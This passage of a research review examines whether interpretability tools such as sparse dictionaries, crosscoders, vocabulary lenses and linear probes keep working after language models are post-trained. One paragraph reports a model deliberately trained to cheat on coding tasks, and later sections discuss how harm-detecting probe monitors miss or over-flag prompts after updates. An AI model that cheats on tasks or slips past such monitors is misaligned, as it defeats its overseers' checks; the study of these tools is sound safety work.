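However, how the damage is split between the text and the model can depend on which is changed first. Galichin and colleagues changed the text first and then the model. Testing the remaining combination, the chat model on web text, would show whether the two effects add up. The conversations come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a 2023 collection that is older than all six chat models, so other models wrote the answers in it. The model's share of the damage might be larger or smaller if the chat models processed their own answers.

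Qwen2.5 was an exception, with hardly any deterioration in any setting. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in the training data of Qwen's base models. If they are right, these base models already partly resemble chat models, which would make it easier for a dictionary to transfer from one to the other. "Base" would then mean different things in different model families, which affects every comparison between families in this literature.

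They also fitted new dictionaries on the chat models, using half a billion tokens of conversation. These explained about 9 points more of the variance than the frozen dictionaries did. The frozen dictionaries had lost 7 to 8 points, so the new ones did slightly better on chat models than the originals had done on base models, with a quarter of the training data. By this score, post-training did not make the activations harder to reconstruct. However, the new dictionaries had the advantage of training on the kind of text used in the test, and conversations may be easier to reconstruct than web pages. Fitting a dictionary on the base model with the same conversations would remove that advantage.

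### Old features or new ones

The researchers who ran the first transfer tests thought a frozen dictionary might work on a chat model simply because the activations had hardly changed. Galichin and colleagues think this is only part of the explanation. They ran base and chat models on the same 10 million tokens of web text and measured how often the two activations for a token had a cosine similarity below 0.9. This happened for 13 per cent of tokens at the early and late layers and 17 per cent at the middle layers (medians across the six model pairs).

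On these tokens they computed two ratios. One divides the dictionary's error on the chat activation by the distance between the chat and base activations:

$$\mathrm{ER} = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}(x_{\mathrm{chat}}, \hat{x}_{\mathrm{chat}})}{\mathrm{MSE}(x_{\mathrm{chat}}, x_{\mathrm{base}})}.$$

A value below 1 means the reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is, so the dictionary has captured some of what changed. The values ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The other ratio measures the overlap between the sets of active features. It is the number of features active in both models divided by the number active in at least one, and it ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. If each model has 100 active features, a ratio of 0.1 means they share about 18, and 0.5 means they share about 67.

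Galichin and colleagues conclude that post-training mainly changes when existing features are active, which they call feature drift. On this view, a chat model combines the base model's concepts in new ways. The overlap is strikingly low, but a baseline would make it more informative. The tokens were chosen because their activations had moved, and a random displacement of the same size would also replace some of the 100 features, particularly the weakest ones. Weighting the overlap by feature strength would show whether the strong features changed or only the weak ones. Good reconstruction is not decisive either, because a dictionary with 65,536 directions can rebuild part of almost any vector.

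Their study of refusal compared the features that respond to harmful instructions in the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. In the chat model, they took the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless instructions, a direction that earlier work had linked to refusal. They then looked for features of the base dictionary that were more active on harmful instructions than on harmless ones, once in each model. The best combination of 64 features chosen in the chat model had a cosine of 0.51 with the refusal direction, against 0.34 for 64 features chosen in the base model. Only five features were on both lists, so the features that respond to harmful instructions largely differ between the two models.

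Part of the difference may be due to format, because Galichin and colleagues read the chat model at the end of its chat template and the base model, which has no template, at a line break after the instruction. The match is also incomplete. A cosine of 0.51 means that the 64 features account for about a quarter of the direction's squared length ($0.51^2 = 0.26$). The rest could be other old features or something the base dictionary does not contain.

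Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, went looking for features of the second kind. They trained crosscoders on a middle layer of base Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using both web and chat text. A crosscoder computes one strength $f_j$ for each feature from the two models' activations together, and gives the feature a separate direction in each model:

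$$\hat{h}^{\mathrm{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\mathrm{base}} + b^{\mathrm{base}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\mathrm{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\mathrm{chat}} + b^{\mathrm{chat}}.$$

If a feature matters only in the chat model, the length of its base direction should shrink to nearly zero. Minder and colleagues therefore label a feature "chat-only" when its base direction is at most about a fifth as long as its chat direction.

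Most of these labels turned out to be wrong with the older kind of crosscoder, which penalises each feature's strength multiplied by the lengths of its directions. If both models represent a concept with strength 5 and a direction of length 1, the crosscoder can store it as one shared feature, at a penalty of $5 \times (1 + 1) = 10$, or as a chat-only feature and a base-only feature that are always active together, at a penalty of $5 + 5 = 10$. The penalties are equal, so training does not favour the correct, shared description. The penalty can also push a base direction to zero when the concept is merely weaker in the base model. A design called BatchTopK instead limits the number of active features across a batch of texts. The shared description then uses one active feature and the split description uses two, so training favours the shared one.

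Minder and colleagues checked the chat-only labels by calculating what multiple of each labeled feature's direction best fits each model's activations. A multiple near zero for the base model means the feature is absent there, while equal multiples mean it is equally present in both models. They ran this test separately on the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it misses. Most of the 3,176 chat-only features in the older crosscoder failed, while most of those in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed.

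The surviving features are easy to describe. One is active on questions about the model's own experiences, such as when it was last scared, but much less active on the same question about people in general. Another responds to false statements by the user, and several respond to different grounds for refusal. About 40 per cent are active mainly on the special tokens that mark the turns of a conversation. The surviving features also influence behaviour. Minder and colleagues ranked 3,176 features of the BatchTopK crosscoder by how specific they were to chat and split them into two halves. They added each half separately to the base model's activations, then ran the chat model's later layers on the result. Near the start of a response, the more chat-specific half closed 50 per cent of the gap to the chat model's predictions, and the other half only 6 per cent. Over whole responses, though,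 the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct contained at least as much of the difference between the two models as the dictionary did.

This is good evidence that some features are specific to the chat model on the texts used, but it does not rule out feature drift. A crosscoder compares two models on the same text. If the base model uses a direction only for fiction about frightened characters, and the chat model also uses it for questions about its own fears, the new use can appear as a chat-only feature. Minder and colleagues say their method cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in new places. They found likely cases of reuse in the older crosscoder, where 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only feature had directions with a cosine above 0.9. In about 60 per cent of these pairs, the two features were active mostly in different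 contexts. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, no chat-only feature had such a close match among the shared or base-only features. This only weakly supports new directions, because a feature could also be a mixture of old ones, and an equal mixture of two perpendicular features has a cosine of only 0.71 with each of them.

Determining whether a chat-only feature is new would require separating its direction from the occasions when it is active. One could run the base model on a very broad range of text, including text in chat format, and check whether its activations ever vary much along that direction and whether the texts where they do have anything in common. One could also fit several dictionaries on each model using the same conversations. Several are necessary because two dictionaries of the same model also differ. The feature is old if its direction, or a simple mixture that produces it,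 appears regularly in the base model's dictionaries, in which case a dictionary fitted on web text had missed it, and new if it appears only in the chat model's dictionaries. The choice of text can matter, since Galichin and colleagues cite earlier work in which base dictionaries fitted on chat-focused text could approximate refusal directions.

Whether post-training reuses the base model's features or creates new ones matters to anyone who relies on a frozen dictionary. If it reuses them, the dictionary still has entries for them, but their labels may be out of date because they describe the base model's behaviour. If it creates new features, the dictionary has no entries for them, and the information they carry ends up in the reconstruction error, where people who examine only the dictionary's features will miss it.

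### Code against mathematics

Chat models are the best-studied case. The closest thing to a direct comparison of code with mathematics is a small 2024 project in which three researchers applied each of two public dictionaries to a base model and a specialised descendant. One dictionary came from layer 6 of the first-generation Gemma 2B, and the descendant was a version of that model trained on Python code. The other came from layer 8 of Mistral-7B, and the descendant was trained on MetaMath, a set of mathematics problems and solutions. The researchers used about 256,000 tokens from each dictionary's original training text and excluded outliers when they measured loss and variance.

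| Measure | Gemma 2B and its Python version | Mistral-7B and its MetaMath version |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine between the two models' activations | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Added loss, base model | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Added loss, specialised model | 4.21 | 0.16 |
| Variance explained, base model | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| Variance explained, specialised model | −10.27 | 0.58 |
| Active features per token, base then specialised | 54, then 85 | 83, then 90 |
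| Average correlation of a feature's activity in the two models | 0.39 | 0.96 |

The dictionary fails completely on the Python model, where a variance explained of −10.27 means that the squared error is more than eleven times the variance. Always guessing the average activation would have been far more accurate. On the mathematics model, the added loss barely changed, but the share of variance explained fell by ten points. The same pattern appeared in Gemma Scope, where a frozen dictionary looked better when measured by loss than by reconstruction.

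The correlations in the last row come from about 1,000 ordinary features per dictionary. In the Gemma pair, around a tenth of the sampled features still had a correlation above 0.8, so a few may have remained usable even though the dictionary as a whole was useless. The researchers caution that this could be noise. Features that were never active on the sample made up 48 per cent of the Gemma dictionary in the base model and 0.1 per cent in the Python model, but the new activity was very weak. A general shift of the activations could have lifted thousands of silent features just above zero without any of the concepts behind them being present.

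The experiment doesn't show that training on code makes a model harder to read than training on mathematics, because nearly everything else differs between the columns too. The two base models come from different developers, one has 2 billion parameters and the other 7 billion, and the dictionaries differ in width and layer. More seriously, the Python model's developers started from Gemma's chat version rather than base Gemma, and the base dictionary had already failed on that chat version. Determining how much of the 4.21 is due to the code would require a measurement on the chat version at the same layer and with the same dictionary.

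The two models also changed by different amounts. On the web text, with no dictionary inserted, the loss was 0.64 higher for the Python model than for base Gemma, but only 0.16 higher for the mathematics model than for base Mistral. This rough measure and the cosines both suggest that the Python model moved much further from its base model. For vectors of equal length, the Python model's cosine of 0.67 corresponds to a displacement of 81 per cent of the length, compared with 28 per cent for the mathematics model's 0.96. A displacement as large as the Python model's could well make a dictionary fail, whatever the subject of the training data.

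The measurements are also limited because they all used web text like that on which the dictionaries were fitted. None used Python or mathematics, so they don't show how well the dictionaries work on the text a code model mainly processes. The mathematics model might look worse on worked solutions, since changing the text did more damage than changing the model in Galichin and colleagues' chat models. The researchers also deliberately did not refit the dictionaries, so their results apply only to frozen ones. A new dictionary fitted on the Python model might work well.

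The researchers propose measuring the cosine similarity between the two models' activations before relying on a frozen dictionary. In their two cases, the dictionary failed when the similarity was low and worked when it was high. Two cases are too few to set a cut-off, and a shared constant component can inflate the similarity, but the measurement needs only a few thousand tokens and no new dictionary.

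### Medical models and missing ratings

*Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) applied dictionaries from Gemma Scope 2, the successor to Gemma Scope, to MedGemma-4B, Google's model for medical text and images. The dictionaries explained 99.7 per cent of the variance on 100 medical prompts and the same share on 100 general ones. *PSF-Med* (2026), an earlier paper by the same researchers, reports that a dictionary at layer 17 of the same model left 0.54 per cent of the variance unexplained, with about 77 active features per token.

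These scores are excellent, but they are hard to interpret as evidence of transfer. Sadanandan and Behzadan tested whether the share of variance explained was above 95 per cent, and did not compare it with the dictionary's score on the original Gemma. Dictionaries' scores vary widely even on the models they were fitted on. In the table above, the Mistral dictionary explained only 68 per cent of the variance in its own model, and the Gemma dictionary explained 97 per cent. A fall from 99.9 to 99.7 per cent would mean that the unexplained share had tripled. Outlier activations can also push the score towards 100 per cent, regardless of how well the dictionary reconstructs ordinary tokens. It is also unclear which model the dictionaries were fitted on. The paper describes it as base Gemma, but its reference list points to a release for the instruction-tuned 4B model. If the researchers used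 that release, the dictionaries had to transfer across less post-training.

They also examined single features, in addition to reconstruction. One feature at layer 17 was strongly active when a question asked whether a finding was present in an X-ray, and inactive when it asked whether the finding could be ruled out. In one case where rewording the question had flipped the model's answer, undoing the change in this feature restored the original answer. It also recovered 28 per cent of the lost margin between yes and no, compared with an average of 8 per cent for ten other features. A frozen dictionary can therefore yield a feature that has a clear pattern of activity in a medical model and some influence on its answers, though this pattern was seen only in about a dozen questions about one image. Running the same questions through the original Gemma would show whether the feature had kept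 its meaning or acquired a new one.

Minder and colleagues also tried crosscoders on models trained for medical knowledge and models trained for reasoning with reinforcement learning. The two crosscoder designs differed in a similar way on these models, so features falsely identified as unique to the fine-tuned model are not limited to Gemma or to chat training.

It is still unclear whether people can understand a specialised model's features as well as those of its base model. Minder and colleagues had a language model explain each chat-only feature, then scored how well the explanation could be used to pick out new examples. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, features scored about equally well however specific they were to chat. This is encouraging for chat models, but it compares features within one crosscoder, not a base model with its descendant. For code, mathematics and medical models, the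 evidence consists of reconstruction scores, losses and a handful of individual features. Comparing a base model with its descendant would be easiest for chat. Lieberum and colleagues report human ratings of features from base Gemma 2 9B at layers 9, 20 and 31. Their release also includes dictionaries of the same width fitted on the chat version at those layers, but the features in these dictionaries have not yet been rated in this way.

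## Vocabulary lenses before and after post-training

Researchers tested whether a vocabulary lens transfers from a base model to a chat model a year before they tested this for sparse dictionaries, and the first result showed that the lens transferred well. Belrose and colleagues fitted a tuned lens on Meta's LLaMA 13B and applied it to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, using Vicuna's own output matrix. For comparison, they fitted a second lens on Vicuna itself. They trained both lenses on RedPajama, an open reproduction of LLaMA's pretraining data. At each layer, they measured the KL divergence between each lens's prediction and Vicuna's final one. On RedPajama text, the transferred lens was at worst 0.3 bits per byte further from the final prediction than Vicuna's own lens. On a set of chat conversations, they found no significant difference between the two. They concluded that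 fine-tuning hardly affects the representations the lens uses, so researchers would seldom need to fit new lenses for fine-tuned models.

An English token averages about four bytes, so the worst-case penalty of 0.3 bits per byte is about 1.2 bits, or 0.8 nats, per token. The result on conversations is limited because Belrose and colleagues fitted neither lens on conversations. A lens fitted on Vicuna with chat text might have beaten both.

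Still, a tuned lens can work even when activations shift a good deal. In Pythia 12B, the translation learned for one layer usually performs only modestly worse on nearby layers, though it gets worse as the layers' activation statistics diverge. Light fine-tuning may well change activations less than going to the next layer does. Outlier dimensions are a likely exception, since translations fitted on layers with them did worse on layers without them than the other way round. A lens might therefore also fail on a chat model whose outliers have moved, as they did in Qwen 1.5.

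### When predictions take shape

A lens can work well on a chat model and still show the final answer at a later layer than it does on the base model. Zhou measured this delay with the convergence gap in six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models: Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 with 4 billion parameters, OLMo 2 and Mistral with 7 billion, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. With $p_\ell$ for the prediction decoded from layer $\ell$ and $p_L$ for the final one, the gap is

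$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\ell \,\Vert\, p_L) = \sum_v p_\ell(v)\,\ln\frac{p_\ell(v)}{p_L(v)},$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. In all six pairs, the late gap was larger in the instruction-tuned model.

Sharper final predictions could produce this difference by themselves. Suppose the vocabulary has two words, and at layer 24 the lens gives them 60 and 40 per cent in both models. The base model's final prediction is 80 and 20 per cent, and the chat model's is 98 and 2. The gap at layer 24 is then 0.10 nats for the base model and 0.90 for the chat model, although the intermediate predictions are identical.

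Zhou therefore compared token positions where the two models' final predictions had a similar top probability, entropy and lead over the runner-up. In the late layers, the instruction-tuned models' gap was still larger by 0.43 nats with the logit lens and 0.76 with a tuned lens. But this matching does not control for the probabilities of very unlikely words. Suppose the lens puts 5 per cent of its probability on words that have a probability of one in a million in one final prediction and one in a billion in the other. The two gaps then differ by $0.05 \times \ln 1000$, or 0.35 nats, while the matched quantities barely change. The tuned-lens figure is also reliable only if a lens was fitted on each checkpoint, since a transferred lens could add a penalty of this size, as it did at Vicuna's worst layer.

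A better test is to count how often the top word still changes in the remaining layers, because multiplying every logit by the same number makes a prediction sharper without changing the top word. Zhou found 0.2 more changes per token in the instruction-tuned models. Sharpness therefore cannot easily explain the whole effect, though it probably explains a large part.

In another experiment, on four of the pairs, Zhou ran the same text through the base model and the chat model, with and without the chat template. The table shows how much larger the chat model's late gap was than the base model's, in nats.

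| Author of the text | Chat template | All positions | Positions with matched final predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | Yes | 1.18 | 0.55 |
| Chat model | No | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Base model | Yes | 0.61 | 0.03 |
| Base model | No | 0.43 | 0.01 |

Matching removes more than half of the difference on the chat model's text and nearly all of it on the base model's text, where the intervals for both matched figures include zero. Zhou cautions that the matching was less accurate on the base model's text and relies only on the direction of the unmatched result. The results still leave open whether chat models settle later on any text or mainly on text like their own.

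To locate the delay, Zhou swapped MLPs between the base and chat models in five pairs while holding the text fixed, leaving out DeepSeek because its MLPs work differently. Each swap involved about 40 per cent of the layers. Putting the chat model's late MLPs into the base model raised the gap over the last fifth of the network by 0.34 nats, while early and middle MLPs hardly changed it. Putting the base model's late MLPs into the chat model lowered the gap by 0.51 nats, compared with 0.10 for early MLPs and 0.23 for middle ones. Random changes of matched size had almost no effect.

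A rerun supported only half of this. The base model's late MLPs again lowered the chat model's gap, by 0.63 nats, but the chat model's late MLPs raised the base model's gap by only 0.07 nats, and the interval included zero. MLPs from just before the late window also lowered the chat model's gap. Late MLPs therefore seem to contribute to the delay in chat models, but they may not be enough to cause it in a base model.

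Zhou also let the Gemma chat model write freely with the base model's late MLPs. Judges preferred the original chat model's assistant style in 94.7 per cent of comparisons. However, the altered model answered only two fewer of 60 multiple-choice questions correctly, and it solved three more of 40 reasoning problems. These samples are small, but they suggest that the late layers affect wording more than content. For example, when asked for the capital of France, a base model might continue with "Paris", while a chat model might begin "The capital". If a lens on the chat model showed "Paris" at layer 24 and "The" at the end, the convergence gap at layer 24 would be large even though the answer was readable there.

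The choice of layer can also mislead, so a base model and its post-trained versions should be compared over a range of layers. Suppose the right word reaches the top of the lens's ranking at layer 22 in the base model and at layer 26 in the chat model. A comparison at layer 24 makes the chat model look unreadable, and a comparison at layer 28 shows no difference. Even at layer 24, a probe might find the answer in the chat model, in directions that the output matrix does not use.

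### The Jacobian lens

The next word is a poor target for anyone who wants to read intermediate steps. Anthropic researchers released an alternative in 2026. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculate how a small change in an activation would affect the model's output, at that position and later in the text, and average the effect over many texts:

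$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{JacobianLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The fraction is a Jacobian, a matrix that shows how much a tiny change in each number of the layer-$\ell$ activation at position $t$ changes each number of the final activation at position $t'$. The average covers all positions $t$, all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards, and 1,000 texts of 128 tokens that resemble pretraining data. The top words are those that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to write, either next or later in the text.

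On a question that required the model to work out the colour of Mars, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The tuned lens showed "red" from an early layer, and the logit lens showed fragments until much later. Gurnee and colleagues built six sets of prompts, each prompt with a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The Jacobian lens recovered more of these concepts than the other two on every set, although it was the worst of the three at predicting the next word. They counted a concept as recovered if it ranked high at any layer, so a delay of a few layers would not lower the score.

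They also compared a production Claude model with its base model. In one prompt, a user mentions having taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and adds that the pain is gone. Partway through the user's message, the top words in the post-trained model included "unsafe" and "dangerous". In the base model they were "pain", "now" and "feels". Small sets of prompts about bereavement, hazards and withheld answers showed the same pattern. Related words appeared in both models once the reply began, but typically only the post-trained model had them near the top during the user's message.

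With this lens, post-training can make a concept legible earlier in the text, but the base model may already have contained the information. In another experiment, past-tense sentences moved a linear probe for tense by about six standard deviations, yet the word "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking. Fitting a probe for danger on the base model and reading it at the same point in the Tylenol message would help show whether it did. It also matters whether the two Claude models shared a lens. Gurnee and colleagues say they applied it "identically to both", which could mean one shared lens or two fitted in the same way.

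### One lens, two output matrices

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, compared Olmo-3-7B before and after post-training. Dalton used the same Jacobian lens, fitted on the base model, for the checkpoints after SFT, DPO and RLVR. The texts were worked additions with steps such as "9 + 1 (carry-over) = 10". Dalton read layer 23 just before the carried digit and just before the result, and recorded the rank of the number that came next. Each reading used either the checkpoint's own output step (final normalisation and output matrix) or the base model's. The table gives median ranks over 30 carries, where 1 is best.

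| Checkpoint | Carried digit, own output step | Carried digit, base output step | Result, own output step | Result, base output step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1,136 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| DPO | 33,643 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| RLVR | 49,591 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Olmo's vocabulary has about 100,000 entries, so a median rank of 49,591 is roughly what a random order would give. But the first column of ranks alone does not show that post-training erased the carried digit from layer 23, because the base model's output step puts the digit at or near the top when applied to the same activations. Linear probes that Dalton fitted separately on the SFT and RLVR checkpoints also recovered carries about equally well.

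Belrose and colleagues had also combined an old translation with a new output matrix and lost little. Dalton's result column shows that the combination can work in Olmo too, but the paper does not explain why it fails before the carried digit. Refitting the lens on each checkpoint would show whether the checkpoint's own output step then works at that point. The 30 carries are also a selective sample, because Dalton chose steps that strongly influenced the later text.

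A frozen lens can keep two numbers in the same order while their probabilities change. Before the result of "6 + 8 + 1 = 15", the lens with the base model's output step ranked 14, the sum without the carry, above 15 in all four checkpoints. But the probability of 14 fell from 37 per cent in the base model to 3 per cent after RLVR, and that of 15 fell from 7.5 to 1.2 per cent. A probability threshold set on the base model could therefore miss a number after post-training even though the order had not changed.

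### The text used to fit the lens

Two lenses can give different readings of the same model. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted Jacobian lenses on English and on Chinese web text and applied them to the same activations. On Qwen3.5-9B, the two lenses had different top words for 51 to 80 per cent of prompts, depending on the layer. On Ministral-3-8B, the figure was 64 to 100 per cent, whereas two lenses fitted on different texts in the same language differed on only 1 to 10 per cent. For one Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the United Kingdom, the English lens gave "London" and the Chinese lens gave the Chinese word for London.

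As that example suggests, lenses can produce different top words for the same content. He and colleagues broke each word's score down into features of the output matrix, which both lenses share. At layer 26 of Qwen, the top words differed on 51 per cent of prompts, but the same feature contributed most to both scores on 75 per cent. Scoring a lens by a list of words in one language could therefore understate what it recovers. Gurnee and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in their tests when they fitted lenses on narrower corpora. The two results are compatible because lenses can recover a concept equally often while favouring different words for it.

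The texts used to fit lenses vary widely. Dalton's lens used 616 generic sequences, and the public collection *jacobian lens* provides lenses fitted on 100 Wikipedia passages. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) uses one lens, fitted on the original Qwen3-8B with 24 texts of step-by-step reasoning, to read every model in the study. The compute needed to fit a lens gives people a reason to reuse one. He and colleagues needed about 11 GPU-hours to fit a lens on 100 texts for Qwen3.5-9B, and estimate about 110 for the 1,000 texts in Anthropic's recipe.

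If a researcher fits one lens on a code model with code and another on a sibling mathematics model with worked solutions, the lenses may differ because of the fitting text even if the models represent a concept identically. He et al. varied the language of the text, so the size of this effect for code, mathematics and chat is unknown.

### A comparison of training domains

None of these studies isolates the effect of the training domain. The comparisons using Vicuna and Zhou's pairs are between base models and chat models, and Olmo's training included substantial mathematics and reasoning data at every stage. Gurnee and colleagues read checkpoints before and after reinforcement learning on code. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" became more prominent on coding prompts, but the training was designed to produce a model that cheats on coding tasks. The result concerns that behaviour and doesn't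 measure how legible other concepts became.

An informative experiment would fine-tune one base model separately on code, mathematics and chat, and repeat each run with several random seeds. All runs would use the same objective, number of steps and amount of text, and one teacher model would write all the responses. The test concepts should come from plain text that favours none of the three domains, such as the unnamed country in a two-step question about its capital.

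The researcher would read every checkpoint with the base model's lens, once using the base model's output step and once using the checkpoint's own. They would then read each checkpoint with two refitted lenses, one fitted on the same generic text for every checkpoint and one on text from the checkpoint's own domain. They should record the concept's best rank at any layer and the first layer where it ranks highly, so that a concept that only appears later is not counted as lost. Linear probes at the same positions would help show whether a concept missing from the lens output is still in the activations.

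If the base lens worked less well on the code model than on the others, but a lens refitted on generic text worked equally well on all of them, then code training would have made the base lens less suitable without making the concepts less legible. If the refitted lens also worked less well on the code model at every layer while probes still succeeded, the concepts would have become harder to read as words, though the information would still be there. For a 9-billion-parameter model, fitting two lenses on the base model and on one run from each domain would take about 90 GPU-hours at 100 texts per lens.

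## Linear probes and concept directions in released models

With a linear probe, unlike a vocabulary lens, researchers can look for a concept that the model is not about to express in its output. They can therefore use probes to test whether post-training affects some concepts more than others. Harmfulness is a natural first concept to test because developers already use probes to flag harmful requests.

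### Harm probes in four model families

Tsatsos tested harm probes on four base models and two successors of each. One successor is the developer's own instruction-tuned model. DeepSeek made the other by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples curated with its reasoning model R1, without reinforcement learning. Tsatsos fitted each probe on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts in which the same alarming words occur in both classes. For example, a safe prompt about killing a Python process has an unsafe counterpart about killing a person. Each probe used the average activation over the prompt's last eight tokens. Tsatsos added no chat template, so all models in a family received the same tokens.

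The table gives AUCs, averaged over eight rounds, on prompt types that Tsatsos left out of the fitting. The last column gives the angle between the base model's safety direction and the successor's. The safety direction runs from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one.

| Base model | Successor | Base probe on base model | Frozen probe on successor | Refitted probe on successor | Rotation |
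|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Instruction-tuned | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction-tuned | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° |
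| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Instruction-tuned | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17.1° |

The safety direction turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the frozen probe's AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On all eight successors, the refitted probe's AUC was 0.006 to 0.033 higher than the frozen probe's and 0.003 to 0.052 higher than the base probe's on its own model. On these prompts, then, neither distillation nor instruction tuning made harmfulness harder to read. Someone who tested only the frozen probes would have missed most of the improvement.

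The individual figures are imprecise, so the agreement between families is better evidence than any single row. XSTest has only 450 prompts, and any two of the eight rounds share most of their training data. For the distilled mathematics model, even the nominal interval includes a loss of 0.045, and Tsatsos warns that these intervals are too narrow.

Tsatsos also applied the probes to OR-Bench, a benchmark from other researchers, without fitting them on any of its prompts. The task was to separate 655 prompts labeled toxic in the benchmark from 1,319 that sound harmful but are labeled benign. Moving a frozen probe from the base model to a successor changed its AUC by −0.015 to +0.053. Moving it from XSTest to OR-Bench within the same base model lowered its AUC by 0.09 to 0.24. Changing the prompts therefore reduced performance far more than changing the model, as Galichin and colleagues had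 found for dictionaries.

Laubrock found a more extreme case with probes that distinguish human from AI authorship in German texts. In two Gemma 3 models and their post-trained versions, probes fitted on newspaper articles tended to rank short chat messages in the wrong order, with a median AUC of about 0.37. Probes fitted on the chat messages typically reached about 0.83. If a monitor fails after a model update, the cause may therefore be a change in how users write rather than the update itself. Testing the monitor on the old prompts would distinguish between the two.

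### Wording and thresholds

A probe that responds mainly to alarming wording could survive almost any training, since every model has to represent the words of its prompt, so its survival would be weak evidence about harmfulness. Tsatsos therefore compared the probes with a text-only classifier that counted short character sequences. On XSTest this classifier reached an AUC of 0.728, and the base models' probes beat it by 0.15 to 0.20. On OR-Bench it reached 0.640, and the probes beat it by 0.03 to 0.20, with the smallest margin on Llama. The Llama probe's good transfer on OR-Bench is therefore less informative than its transfer on XSTest.

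The probes also raise many false alarms on OR-Bench. At the default threshold of zero, where a probe assigns both classes equal probability, they flagged 29 to 42 per cent of the benign but alarming prompts on the base models and 38 to 68 per cent on the distilled models. The probes' AUC changed by at most 0.042 on the distilled models, so the order of the prompts stayed much the same while the scores rose, as Shire and Kim had found on Mistral-7B.

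Choosing the threshold on different prompts does not solve the problem. Tsatsos set the threshold so that each base probe caught 90 per cent of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. The probes then caught only 19 to 34 per cent of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, even on the models they had been fitted on. An operator who recalibrates a probe after an update needs prompts that resemble the ones users send.

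### Truthfulness and refusal

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared truthfulness with refusal. For truthfulness, they used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, plus a version of Llama whose only post-training was SFT. Their six datasets contain simple true and false statements about cities, Spanish words, inventors, animals, chemical symbols and scientific facts. They defined the truthfulness direction as the average last-token activation on true statements minus the average on false ones. They computed this direction from five datasets and used it as a probe on the sixth.

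Averaged over the six test sets, the accuracies in per cent are:

| Post-trained model | Base probe on base model | Frozen probe on post-trained model | Refitted probe on post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT only | 89.5 | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 89.5 | 93.2 | 92.7 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 86.3 | 89.0 | 87.2 |

Probes read truthfulness at least as well after post-training as before, and the frozen probes did slightly better than the refitted ones. The refitted probes could do worse because the test statements came from a different dataset, and the direction that best fits the post-trained model's activations on five subjects may not be the best one for the sixth. A refitted probe's score is an upper limit only for text like that used to fit it. Du and colleagues describe the cosines between the truthfulness directions of the Llama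 models as high and show them in a heatmap. In Laubrock's tests with negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", refitted probes also identified whether the statements were true, with scores at or near the measurable maximum in every base and post-trained model.

Du and colleagues got a different result for refusal. They computed its direction in the same way, from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. In the Llama family, they describe the cosine similarity between the base model's refusal direction and that of each post-trained model as very low. But for each model they picked the layer and token position where the direction had the strongest effect. The layer was the same in all three Llama models, but the position was the fourth-last token in the base model, the second-last after SFT and the last in the instruction-tuned model. Directions taken from different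 tokens might have a low cosine similarity even within one model. Du and colleagues also used an improvised prompt template for the base model instead of the official one.

Some other evidence does not depend on the difference in position. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen1.5-0.5B, Du and colleagues took the refusal direction from the last token in both the base and post-trained versions. The base model's direction still influenced the post-trained model's responses less than the post-trained model's own direction did. The difference was large in Gemma and smaller in Qwen. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) fine-tuned three base models on a mixture of safety data and ordinary instructions, and the refusal direction moved away from the base model's in all three. Refusal directions do seem to change more than truthfulness directions, though the cosines from Llama probably exaggerate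 the difference.

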